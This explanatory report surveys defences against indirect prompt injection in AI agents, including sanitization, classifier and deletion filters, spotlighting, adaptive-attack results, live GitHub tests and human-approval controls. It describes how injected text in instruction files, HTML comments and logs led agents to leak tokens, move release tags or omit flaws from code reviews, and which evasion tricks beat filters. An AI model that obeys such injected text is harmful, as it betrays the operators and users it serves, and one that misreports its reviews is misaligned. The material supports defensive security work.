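An agent needs the words of a commit message or an image description, so a placeholder can't replace them. The operator can instead clean the text by fixed rules, have a model find injected instructions and block or delete them, or leave the text unchanged and mark it as untrusted. All three methods let some of the outsider's prose reach the agent, so none offers the guarantee that typed values can.

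### Fixed rules

The simplest rules don't interpret what a sentence means. Ordinary software applies them, so they run quickly with little compute, and no wording can make the software skip them.

| Rule | What the software does | What the agent may lose | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Cuts a value off after a set size | The end of a long error report | Any instruction that fits |
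| Removal of invisible characters | Deletes characters that a screen doesn't display | Correct spelling in scripts that need such characters, such as Persian | Visible instructions |
| Link filtering | Replaces web addresses that aren't on an approved list | Links to logs, screenshots and other projects' documentation | Instructions without links, and links to approved sites |
| Field allowlist | Passes on only the fields that the operator has named | Any clue in the other fields | Instructions in the named fields |

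Removing invisible characters mainly helps the people who review the text. A model receives characters that a browser doesn't show, so a title could look harmless to a maintainer and still contain an instruction. Link filtering would probably have stopped Pillar's attack on Ask Gordon, which relied on an outside web address.

### GitHub's cleaned issue text

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product that Noma attacked in *GitLost*, uses versions of all four rules. In GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a post from March, the company accepts that agents in automated workflows "must consume untrusted inputs". GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains how the product cleans the text of an issue, pull request or comment before the agent starts. Suppose someone writes this invented, harmless issue:

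```text
@maria this fixes #118. Restart the service after changing
queue_size. <!-- tested on version 2.4 -->
Full log: http://paste.example.net/81
```

The agent would receive something like this:

```text
`@maria` this `fixes #118`. Restart the service after changing
queue_size. (!-- tested on version 2.4 --)
Full log: (redacted)
```

The backticks around the first two items stop GitHub from notifying Maria or linking issue 118 if the agent repeats the text. The link disappears because it doesn't use HTTPS and its domain isn't on the workflow's list of allowed domains. Removing links this way could delete the most useful part of a bug report. Links to GitHub stay by default, although anyone can publish there.

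The second line of the original also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub hides in its normal page view. Cleaning changes the comment's brackets but keeps its words. In the *Comment and Control* attack on Copilot, the injected text was in such a comment, and the same cleaning would have left the instruction readable.

The software also replaces look-alike letters with standard ones, strips terminal control codes, and cuts the text off at 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines. The 0.5 MB limit is about twice what Kubernetes allows for an object's annotations, so it does little beyond preventing flooding.

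The field allowlist applies to the workflow's prompt, where the author can insert the cleaned title, the cleaned body or both. When GitHub compiles the workflow, it checks the prompt and rejects expressions outside an approved list, such as those that would insert secrets or environment variables.

GitHub has a separate control, integrity filtering, for issues and comments that an agent fetches with its own tools. It checks the author's relationship to the project and whether maintainers have merged the content, then removes anything below a set level of trust before the model sees it. On public repositories, the default filter admits only text by owners, members and collaborators. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* justifies the filter on the grounds that most agents give equal weight to every comment, whoever wrote it.

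Integrity filtering is much stronger than cleaning, but it withholds a stranger's entire bug report from the agent until a trusted reviewer approves it. A project that wants its agent to sort strangers' reports has to lower the integrity level that the filter requires.

GitHub's summary of its protections lists cleaning as a defense only against unwanted mentions and bot triggers, and integrity filtering as a defense against untrusted input and social engineering. That is fair, but a diagram on the same page labels the cleaned text "Safe for AI consumption", which a maintainer could easily take as a promise of protection against prompt injection. The cleaning rules don't alter ordinary prose, such as the issue in *GitLost*, which read like a request from a sales executive.

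### Why an honest instruction is hard to classify

GitHub's rules correctly left the sentence about restarting the service unchanged. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so a new queue size has no effect until the program restarts. An agent that changes the setting without knowing this will conclude that the change didn't work.

The same sentence could also be an attack. Its author might want an outage at the busiest hour of the day, or might have planted a file that runs at the next start. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the sentence alone, because that requires knowing who wrote it, whether it is true and what the agent's task is.

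Imperative grammar doesn't distinguish injected text from honest documentation, which is also full of commands. In Hu and colleagues' study, the detector that looked for instructions also flagged most of the honest tool descriptions. Whether the text was written for a person or a machine isn't much help either, because an infrastructure agent does work that the documentation assigns to a person. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions that an honest author wrote for human readers. Relevance to the task is a better clue, but a careful attacker will write something relevant.

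### Detectors that block a whole record

A classifier detector reads a piece of text, such as a tool result, and returns a verdict or a score for how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the text, so the agent receives either the whole record or none of it.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that detects prompt injections. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool results that contain injected requests, with GPT-4o as the agent. When a well-known override phrase came before each request, Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, it cut the rate only from 34.4% to 33.8%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the phrase rather than the request.

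DataSentinel checks text with a model that its developers deliberately made easy to hijack. It instructs this model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text under test. If the model fails to repeat the string, the text has presumably redirected it, so DataSentinel flags the text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, Wang and colleagues found that DataSentinel reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack only from 42.5% to 36.6%. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 36.6%, which they attribute to false alarms.

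*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo and found it weak. The detector missed 49% of the contaminated tool results, but its false alarm rate was only 0.1%. The two studies may have used different versions or settings. Operators would have to measure false alarms on their own records, because the published rates range from negligible to too high for practical use.

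None of these benchmark comparisons includes Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which missed nearly all the injected text in the two log studies.

Even when a blocking detector catches attacks, it can also keep the agent from doing its job. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested another such detector in *CommandSans*, using AgentDojo and a GPT-4o agent. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% without a detector. An engineer would soon switch off a detector that withheld the logs during an outage.

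### Models that delete the suspect part

Several newer defences delete the suspect words and pass on the rest, so a false alarm costs a sentence instead of a record.

**DataFilter**, an eight-billion-parameter model trained by Wang and colleagues, takes the user's request and the untrusted text and returns the text without the parts it classifies as injected. To build the training data, they took about 19,000 ordinary examples and added versions with an instruction from another example inserted. If the text is JSON, software filters each field name and value separately and then rebuilds the record, so a deletion can't break the format. Few defences cover field names, which carried part of the injected text in Tenet's false Sentry reports.

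On InjecAgent, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from 34.4% to 2.0% for the plain requests that Prompt Guard had missed. On AgentDojo, it stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, and utility fell by only two percentage points.

The filter needs the user's request so that it can keep instructions that bear on the task. An early version that didn't receive the request stopped every AgentDojo attack, but only by discarding everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless to-do items.

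The filter could still delete legitimate text. If a user asks why invoices are late, the sample container record's advice to ask the billing team about memory changes looks irrelevant, so the filter might remove it. Wang and colleagues didn't test infrastructure records, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

**PromptArmor** uses a general-purpose model, with no special training, to check whether text contains an injection and to quote any it finds. It then searches for the quoted passage, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the guard. The attack success rate, which counted an attack as successful if any of four phrasings worked, fell from 54.5% to zero. The agent also completed more of its own tasks under attack, 72% compared with 64%, because it spent less effort on the attacker's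 tasks.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor, whose code was not public, and found a larger loss of utility. Utility without attacks fell from 81.4% to 72.2% because the guard sometimes deleted legitimate content. They had also reworded its prompt, which may explain part of the loss. The choice of guard model also matters. With the older GPT-3.5 as the guard, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.8% and false alarms on 11% of clean tool results.

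**CommandSans** labels each token and deletes those it labels as part of an instruction to an AI system, without seeing the user's request. The model is small and only assigns labels, so injected text can't give it a new task. The training data marks commands to an AI system but not commands to people, such as a request to post a form by Friday.

Das and colleagues tested two versions on AgentDojo. The better one cut the attack success rate from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility without attacks rose from 69% to 77% for GPT-4o and fell from 79% to 74% for Gemini, so these results don't clearly show that it harms utility.

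The results on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in several kinds of document, are less reassuring for infrastructure work, because build logs and pull requests resemble its questions about code much more than its questions about emails. The first version of CommandSans reduced the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5% on the email questions, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% on the code questions, because it deleted the instructions and left the malicious code next to them.

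Das and colleagues also invited experts to try to get past CommandSans in a simple email assistant. The experts knew the design and could see which words CommandSans deleted. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the defence. They found two methods. One was to disguise the spelling of key words, and retraining stopped the known examples. The other was to present a command as a compliance rule, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation of any method that looks for instructions.

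The false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom study didn't look like commands to an AI system either, so CommandSans would probably leave them in place. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a rival method for professional documents, describes this kind of labelling as untested on attacks that don't look like commands. It also suggests, only as a hypothesis, that CommandSans might mistake formal language, such as "shall" in a contract, for commands.

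### Keeping only the expected values

Instead of looking for what is hostile, software can look for what the agent needs. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, do this in three steps:

1. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits.
2. The tool returns its full result.
3. A model extracts only the values that fit the description, and the agent receives those.

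If the agent requests a container's memory limit, it receives the number and never sees the description. This is similar to passing typed values between two models, except that the model decides on the types as it goes. The developer doesn't have to list them in advance, but the operator gives up the firm guarantee because a model also performs the extraction.

When a task needs a long passage of text, Yu and colleagues show the passage to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they treat the passage as suspect and have the model remove the words that triggered the call.

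They ran both parts together on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three fixed styles of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 8–10% without a defence to below 0.4% for every model. Utility also fell sharply. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed dropped from 84% to 45% for Qwen3-32B and from 62% to 48% for gpt-oss-120b.

The check for tool calls would work badly for operations. A log that reports exhausted memory should lead to a tool call, so the check could treat a genuine log as suspect and remove the line that explains the fault. Yu and colleagues saw a version of this problem, where models that reasoned longer mistook normal data for a trigger more often.

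They also point out that a false value in the right format gets through, as it can with other typed values. Their example is a wrong email address that redirects a payment.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes how the untrusted text looks but keeps all its words. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three forms of it in 2024. In each, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

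- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words, usually in place of the spaces.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as Base64, which a capable model can read.

They tested these on 1,000 invented documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from about 60%. In a summarising task, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking caused no measurable loss on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding badly impaired GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made mistakes in decoding, but had little effect on GPT-4.

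Marking removes no words, but it can still damage infrastructure records. YAML uses indentation spaces to show which field belongs to which, and Hines and colleagues acknowledge that datamarking may not suit code. Container tags and other values without spaces would receive no marks.

Google tested a variant of spotlighting on Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, and that it mostly preserved the quality of summaries. Hines and colleagues had intended the markers to show the model where the text came from. If the benefit comes from garbling familiar phrases instead, spotlighting is more like the URL encoding that spoiled some of the AIOpsDoom attacks, and an injection with unfamiliar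 phrasing might still work.

### Attackers who adapt

Nearly all the results so far come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote before they saw the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get prohibited answers) still work when the attacker can respond to them. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked each defence with methods that try a text, measure how close it came to working, and revise it. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

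Most of the 12 defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. It went from about 1% to over 95% for spotlighting on AgentDojo, and from 2% to 96% for Meta-SecAlign, the specially trained model. The rate also exceeded 90% for Prompt Guard, but was 71% for PIGuard, a similar detector. The attackers got past DataSentinel in every case. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

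The successful texts often presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. Many contained nothing obviously hostile, so a detector could flag them only by also flagging a lot of legitimate text. The restart sentence poses the same problem, but here a patient attacker searches for such wording.

One of the researchers then ran the search against the defences in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The table compares those AgentDojo results with AgentDojo results for the strongest of four fixed attacks on a GPT-4o agent.

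| Defence | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 32.1% | 99% | 77.3% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

The adaptive figures come from many attempts with feedback, so a determined attacker who could keep testing would usually find a hostile commit message that gets past DataFilter. The 83% figure is not the share of all hostile commit messages that would get through.

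The results are a little unfair to spotlighting. Wang and colleagues tested it with delimiters, and Nasr and colleagues also describe it as using them, but Hines and colleagues had advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbol can imitate it. The figures for adaptive attacks are therefore little evidence of how well datamarking or encoding works.

### The defenders' replies

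Shi and colleagues had already tested PromptArmor against an adaptive attack and reported a success rate of 0.34%, far below the later 93%. Their attacker was much weaker than the later one. It used an automated tool to develop general templates, and they kept the best five. Developing the templates to evade PromptArmor mostly produced worse attacks. Even with PromptArmor switched off, they succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates that the same tool had developed against an undefended agent.

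Similarly, the adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand never succeeded against DataFilter on AgentDojo, but an automated search succeeded 83% of the time. They call the search "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario" because it assumes that the attacker knows the system and its defences. They recommend DataFilter as a practical measure for the short and medium term.

Whether that scenario is unrealistic depends on where the agent works. In a public repository, anyone can read the workflow file, copy the project and test attacks on the copy, as Khan and Aikido did. DataFilter and Prompt Guard are also free to download, so an attacker can privately test attacks on them too. The adaptive figures are therefore the better guide for public repositories. An attacker who writes into a company's logs, however, usually can't see what the agent does next, and would have to hope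 that text developed elsewhere also works there.

Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as easy to deploy and able to block unsophisticated attacks, but they found that combining several did not stop adaptive ones. DataFilter adds less than 0.6 seconds and a small fraction of a cent to a task, so it is worth using against text that someone has pasted into hundreds of repositories.

Later work has only partly adopted adaptive testing. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, by trial and error, against seven defences, including PromptArmor, DataFilter, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel. But Yu and colleagues, writing three months after *The Attacker Moves Second*, still tested tool-result parsing only against fixed attacks. The attack success rates they reported, under 0.4%, are therefore comparable with PromptArmor's and DataFilter's figures from before adaptive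 testing, and an operator shouldn't assume that they would hold up any better against adaptive attacks.

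## Permissions and approval when injected text gets through

A determined attacker can usually find wording that gets past a filter, so an operator also has to limit what the agent can do after reading injected text. David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that restrict the system's actions, not just on keeping hostile text away from the model.

In the worst case, an injection can make an agent misuse any tool it has, causing as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. David C suggests that a job may not suit a language model if the operator can't accept the risk that remains after every precaution.

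David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would lose its privileged tools. The rule is harder to follow in operations. A visitor who fails to log in has no right to restart anything, so an agent that had read the record of the failed login couldn't restart the login service either, even if the service was broken. Most practical defences compromise by letting the agent read widely but making any change depend on something other than the model's judgement, such as a fixed rule or a person's approval.

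Even rare failures add up when an agent runs all day. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports a calculation by AWS chief executive Matt Garman about agents' errors in general. An agent that errs in 0.1% of steps has only a little over a one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

### Live tests on GitHub

The best evidence on these defences comes from GitInject, a framework for attacking agents in real GitHub workflows. Isbarov and colleagues published it in June 2026 and revised the paper in November. Most benchmarks simulate an agent's tools, but GitInject runs the actual workflow on GitHub:

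1. It creates a public repository containing the workflow, some code and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It puts the injected text in a pull request, an issue or a file.
3. It triggers the event, and GitHub starts the agent.
4. When the run finishes, it checks what happened, for example whether a public comment now contains a token.
5. It deletes the repository.

The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. The attacks aimed to steal credentials, get unsafe code through a review, list private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario five times with each model they tested it on, and 15 of the 23 succeeded against at least one model.

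The researchers ran four of the five workflows with their vendors' published settings. They changed the trigger in Google's workflow because GitHub otherwise withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests. Google's documentation includes a security warning about the trigger they chose.

One attack that the researchers discarded put instructions in the failure message of a software test. A workflow for repairing failed builds copied the message from the build log into Claude's prompt. When the researchers used the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag, the Git marker for a published version, to unreviewed code in all five runs. When they used an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks for a detail that GitHub doesn't supply when a pull request comes from a fork. The live tests showed that only someone with permission to push code could exploit the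 flaw, whereas a simulation would have made it look serious and open to anyone.

### Pull request text and instruction files

Many projects contain an instruction file for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where maintainers explain the project's conventions. The agent's software loads this file as trusted guidance before the agent looks at a pull request. But the workflow usually loads the version of the code that the pull request proposes, so if an outsider has added or changed the instruction file, the model receives the outsider's text as trusted guidance.

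The table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the tests of Cline's workflow.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue body | Text in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
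| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in a pull request or issue body, but seven obeyed both attacks in an instruction file. To test whether the route made the difference, Isbarov and colleagues sent two texts by both routes to each of the seven models that had obeyed an instruction file. In 10 of the 14 comparisons, the text succeeded only in the instruction file. In the other four, it succeeded by both routes.

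Small changes in wording didn't affect whether the injection succeeded. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two injected texts and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 succeeded when placed in an instruction file and failed when placed in the body of a pull request.

An instruction file isn't a metadata field, but the result matters for metadata because the only change was the status the software gave to the stranger's words. Training had apparently taught most of these models to be wary of pull request text, but that wariness doesn't help when the software presents an outsider's text as the operator's. A model that resists hostile text in a tool result might well obey the same text if it were in an image's description and a developer pasted that description into the agent's standing instructions.

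The researchers repeated two of the attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both attacks also succeeded there in every run when placed in an instruction file. When placed in the body of a pull request, both failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but the credential theft succeeded in all five runs on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the agent there didn't separate the two kinds of text, but they didn't confirm this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab Duo.

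Newer models may resist this attack, but the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their companies, both resisted the instruction files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini tested, obeyed both files. Isbarov and colleagues sensibly decline to call the resistance a trend, and advise defenders not to assume that the next release will solve the problem.

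### What the countermeasures stopped

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They measured utility with five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting vulnerable code or out-of-date documentation.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5/5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5/5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4/5 |
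| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4/5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4/5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4/5 |
| Low-cost combination: token, tools and Markdown | 2 of 9 | 4/5 |
| Low-cost combination plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3/5 |

GitHub's standard step for downloading a project's code saves an access token on the runner by default. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this, and it stopped three attacks without reducing utility. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the step, with or without an agent. This is a simple example of narrowing credentials, because the agent can't reach the token to leak it. The setting doesn't protect other secrets, however, and one attack still recovered Google's model key from elsewhere on the runner.

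Removing Markdown files worked in these tests because the instruction files were Markdown. But it also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer, and it misses custom commands that some agents load from other file types. A project would have to update its list of files to remove as vendors add features.

Two attacks got past the low-cost combination. One used the body of a pull request to manipulate the review. The other made the agent process a very long body and write a long reply, which cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request. Even when the agent refused, the owner paid $0.32, because the provider charges for the text the model reads. Limiting the size of the body before the agent starts would reduce this cost. This is one of the few cases where a length limit on a free-text field addresses the harm directly.

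Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks without any other defence. Adding the low-cost combination stopped no more attacks and left one more ordinary task undone. The combination could still help if an attacker takes over a trusted account, or if a hostile instruction file is already in the project. Isbarov and colleagues also point out that the perfect score reflects the choice of attacks, since all nine came from outsiders. Because the filter refuses all outsiders, a project that set up the agent to review their contributions loses much of its reason for having one.

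An author filter controls who can start the agent but doesn't limit whose text the agent reads. It wouldn't have stopped the *Comment and Control* attack on Copilot, because a maintainer started the agent by assigning it a stranger's issue. The filter also has no obvious equivalent for telemetry, because a website has to log requests from strangers.

### Why a review can still be wrong

Restricting tools can stop an agent from reading a password or posting it, but four of the five attacks that survived tool restriction needed neither, because they worked by changing the agent's opinion. In one, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should comment on. Claude raised only minor points and left out the flaw, but it reported the flaw when the instruction file was absent.

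The harm in this case is that the agent's review left out the most important problem. The agent ran no forbidden command, so a permission system had nothing to block. Taking away the agent's power to merge code didn't stop any of the nine attacks from achieving its original aim. A maintainer would have to make the final decision, but would do so after reading the incomplete review.

An agent's outage report can mislead in the same way, as the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom study did. To catch a wrong verdict, an operator needs an independent check, such as a conventional code scanner or an engineer who reads the change before seeing the agent's opinion.

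### What five runs can establish

On GitHub, every combination of attack, workflow and model succeeded in all five runs or in none, but five runs are too few to establish a true success rate of 100% or 0%. Isbarov and colleagues calculate 95% confidence intervals of 56.6% to 100% for combinations that succeeded every time and 0% to 43.4% for those that failed every time.

They use the Wilson interval. After n runs with no successes, its upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. Getting the limit below 1% would take about 380 runs without a success.

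The test results are more informative together than individually. None of the more than 50 combinations produced mixed results, but many would have if success rates were near 40%. Most of the true rates are therefore probably close to zero or 100%. However, any one attack with a 10% success rate would still fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

The "none of nine" in the table of defences counts scenarios, so it isn't an attack success rate. It is also little evidence of whether the defence would stop an attacker who writes new text to get around it.

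### Checks on proposed commands

The simplest way for software to check a tool call before carrying it out is to compare the command with a list. Blocking known bad commands is weak because there is often another way to get the same result, as Guan found after Anthropic blocked one command in its security reviewer. Allowing only approved commands is stronger, but an attacker can still exploit seemingly harmless ones. The Google workflow in GitInject let the agent run five basic commands for printing and searching text. Injected text in an instruction file led the agent to use them to find a GitHub token and include it in a public comment.

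Checking only the command's name would therefore miss the danger. The check also has to cover which files the command may read and where its output may go.

In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a product that checks agents' behaviour against rules. Mzekandaba reports that it relies on automated reasoning, which uses mathematical proof to check whether something satisfies a rule. AWS promises mathematical certainty, but this can only apply to the rules as the operator wrote them. For example, software could prove that a recommended restart affects only test servers, but not that the log entry containing the recommendation was true.

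### Permissions in AWS's operations agent

AWS's security guidance for AWS DevOps Agent (called AWS Ops Agent in the newest entries of AWS's *Document history*) lists several protections against prompt injection. One is that the agent's tools can't change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. Another is a journal of the agent's reasoning and actions that the agent can't edit, so injected text can't make the agent hide what it did.

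The restriction on changes is no longer absolute. According to its *What's new* page, AWS introduced "directed actions" on 25 August 2026, which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but the customer must enable any that create or modify resources.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature and quotes AWS's rules for it. A change goes ahead only if it meets all these conditions:

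- The role that the customer gave the agent permits the operation.
- The operation is on AWS's own list of supported actions.
- An operator approves it. The agent pauses until then.
- It isn't something the agent always refuses, such as deleting a resource.

AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. This limit matters because AWS's ready-made role allows almost everything except changes to identities and access. If injected text influenced the agent after an approval, those credentials wouldn't let it change a different resource.

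AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes an approval as a structured reply that identifies the paused tool call. A log line such as "the operator has already agreed" shouldn't count as an approval.

The limits can block legitimate repairs. When Takayama deliberately broke a database connection, the agent worked out a repair but couldn't carry it out because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In a second test, the agent asked for approval to restore a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the repair worked. In December, AWS added documentation for running a repair plan one stage at a time and rolling back its changes.

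AWS also makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data. This is reasonable for resource tags but much less realistic for a public website's logs, so customers who run public websites get more protection from the narrow credentials than from the advice about trusted data.

### Run modes in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a Review mode, in which it proposes changes and waits for approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts. New agents default to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. An operator who checked only the agent's general setting could wrongly believe that every repair needed approval.

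Even in Review mode, approval covers only changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without asking, unless the operator adds separate controls. It also runs commands that read Azure resources immediately. An attacker could therefore use an injection to try to make the agent collect private information and email it out without triggering an approval request. Operators who worry about leaks should restrict the email and messaging tools first.

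Permissions are a separate control that determines which resources the agent can reach. If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask to borrow a user's access temporarily. A user with broad access can therefore extend an agent's narrow role by approving one request.

### How carefully people review requests

Approval can come before the agent starts or before it makes a change. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve workflow runs for outside contributors. Isbarov and colleagues consider this effective while the maintainer withholds approval, because the agent never reads the injected text. Once the maintainer approves the run, the agent reads that text with the same powers it would have had without the approval step. The maintainer therefore has to check the contribution for injected text, including changes to instruction files and comments that GitHub hides in its normal view.

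When a change requires approval, a reviewer has to judge the agent's proposal. In Microsoft's sample request, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart and warns of up to a minute of downtime. The request shows the agent's diagnosis but not the telemetry behind it, so it could look exactly the same if an attacker had planted the diagnosis.

There is little direct evidence of how often reviewers would notice a harmful proposal, particularly when the false diagnosis behind it is as convincing as those in the AIOpsDoom study. Isbarov and colleagues studied agents that ran without approval, and neither the AIOpsDoom nor the LogJack study measured how many harmful proposals engineers would approve.

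Careful review is also hard to sustain when injected requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 results from an injection, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and will have little reason to change until something goes wrong. Approving a tool for a whole session, as Ask Gordon allows, reduces interruptions but also removes the chance to notice the one bad request.

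Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous. This is a fair way to learn whether the agent handles ordinary faults well, but it is poor evidence of safety against injection because those weeks may not have included an attack. An attacker could also aim for one of the actions that no longer need approval, such as restarting a busy service.

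Approval is probably most useful for rare actions whose effects an engineer can see in the request itself. In Straiker's coffee shop demonstration, a reviewer who saw a request to give a supposed monitoring container extensive access to the underlying machine would have had good reason to refuse, even without knowing that the health record was false.

For routine repairs, the reviewer needs a fact from a source that the attacker can't write to. If the agent proposes rolling a service back to an earlier version, the reviewer can check the deployment history to see when the current version went live. If the errors began three weeks later, the current version is an unlikely cause, however convincing the agent's explanation is.
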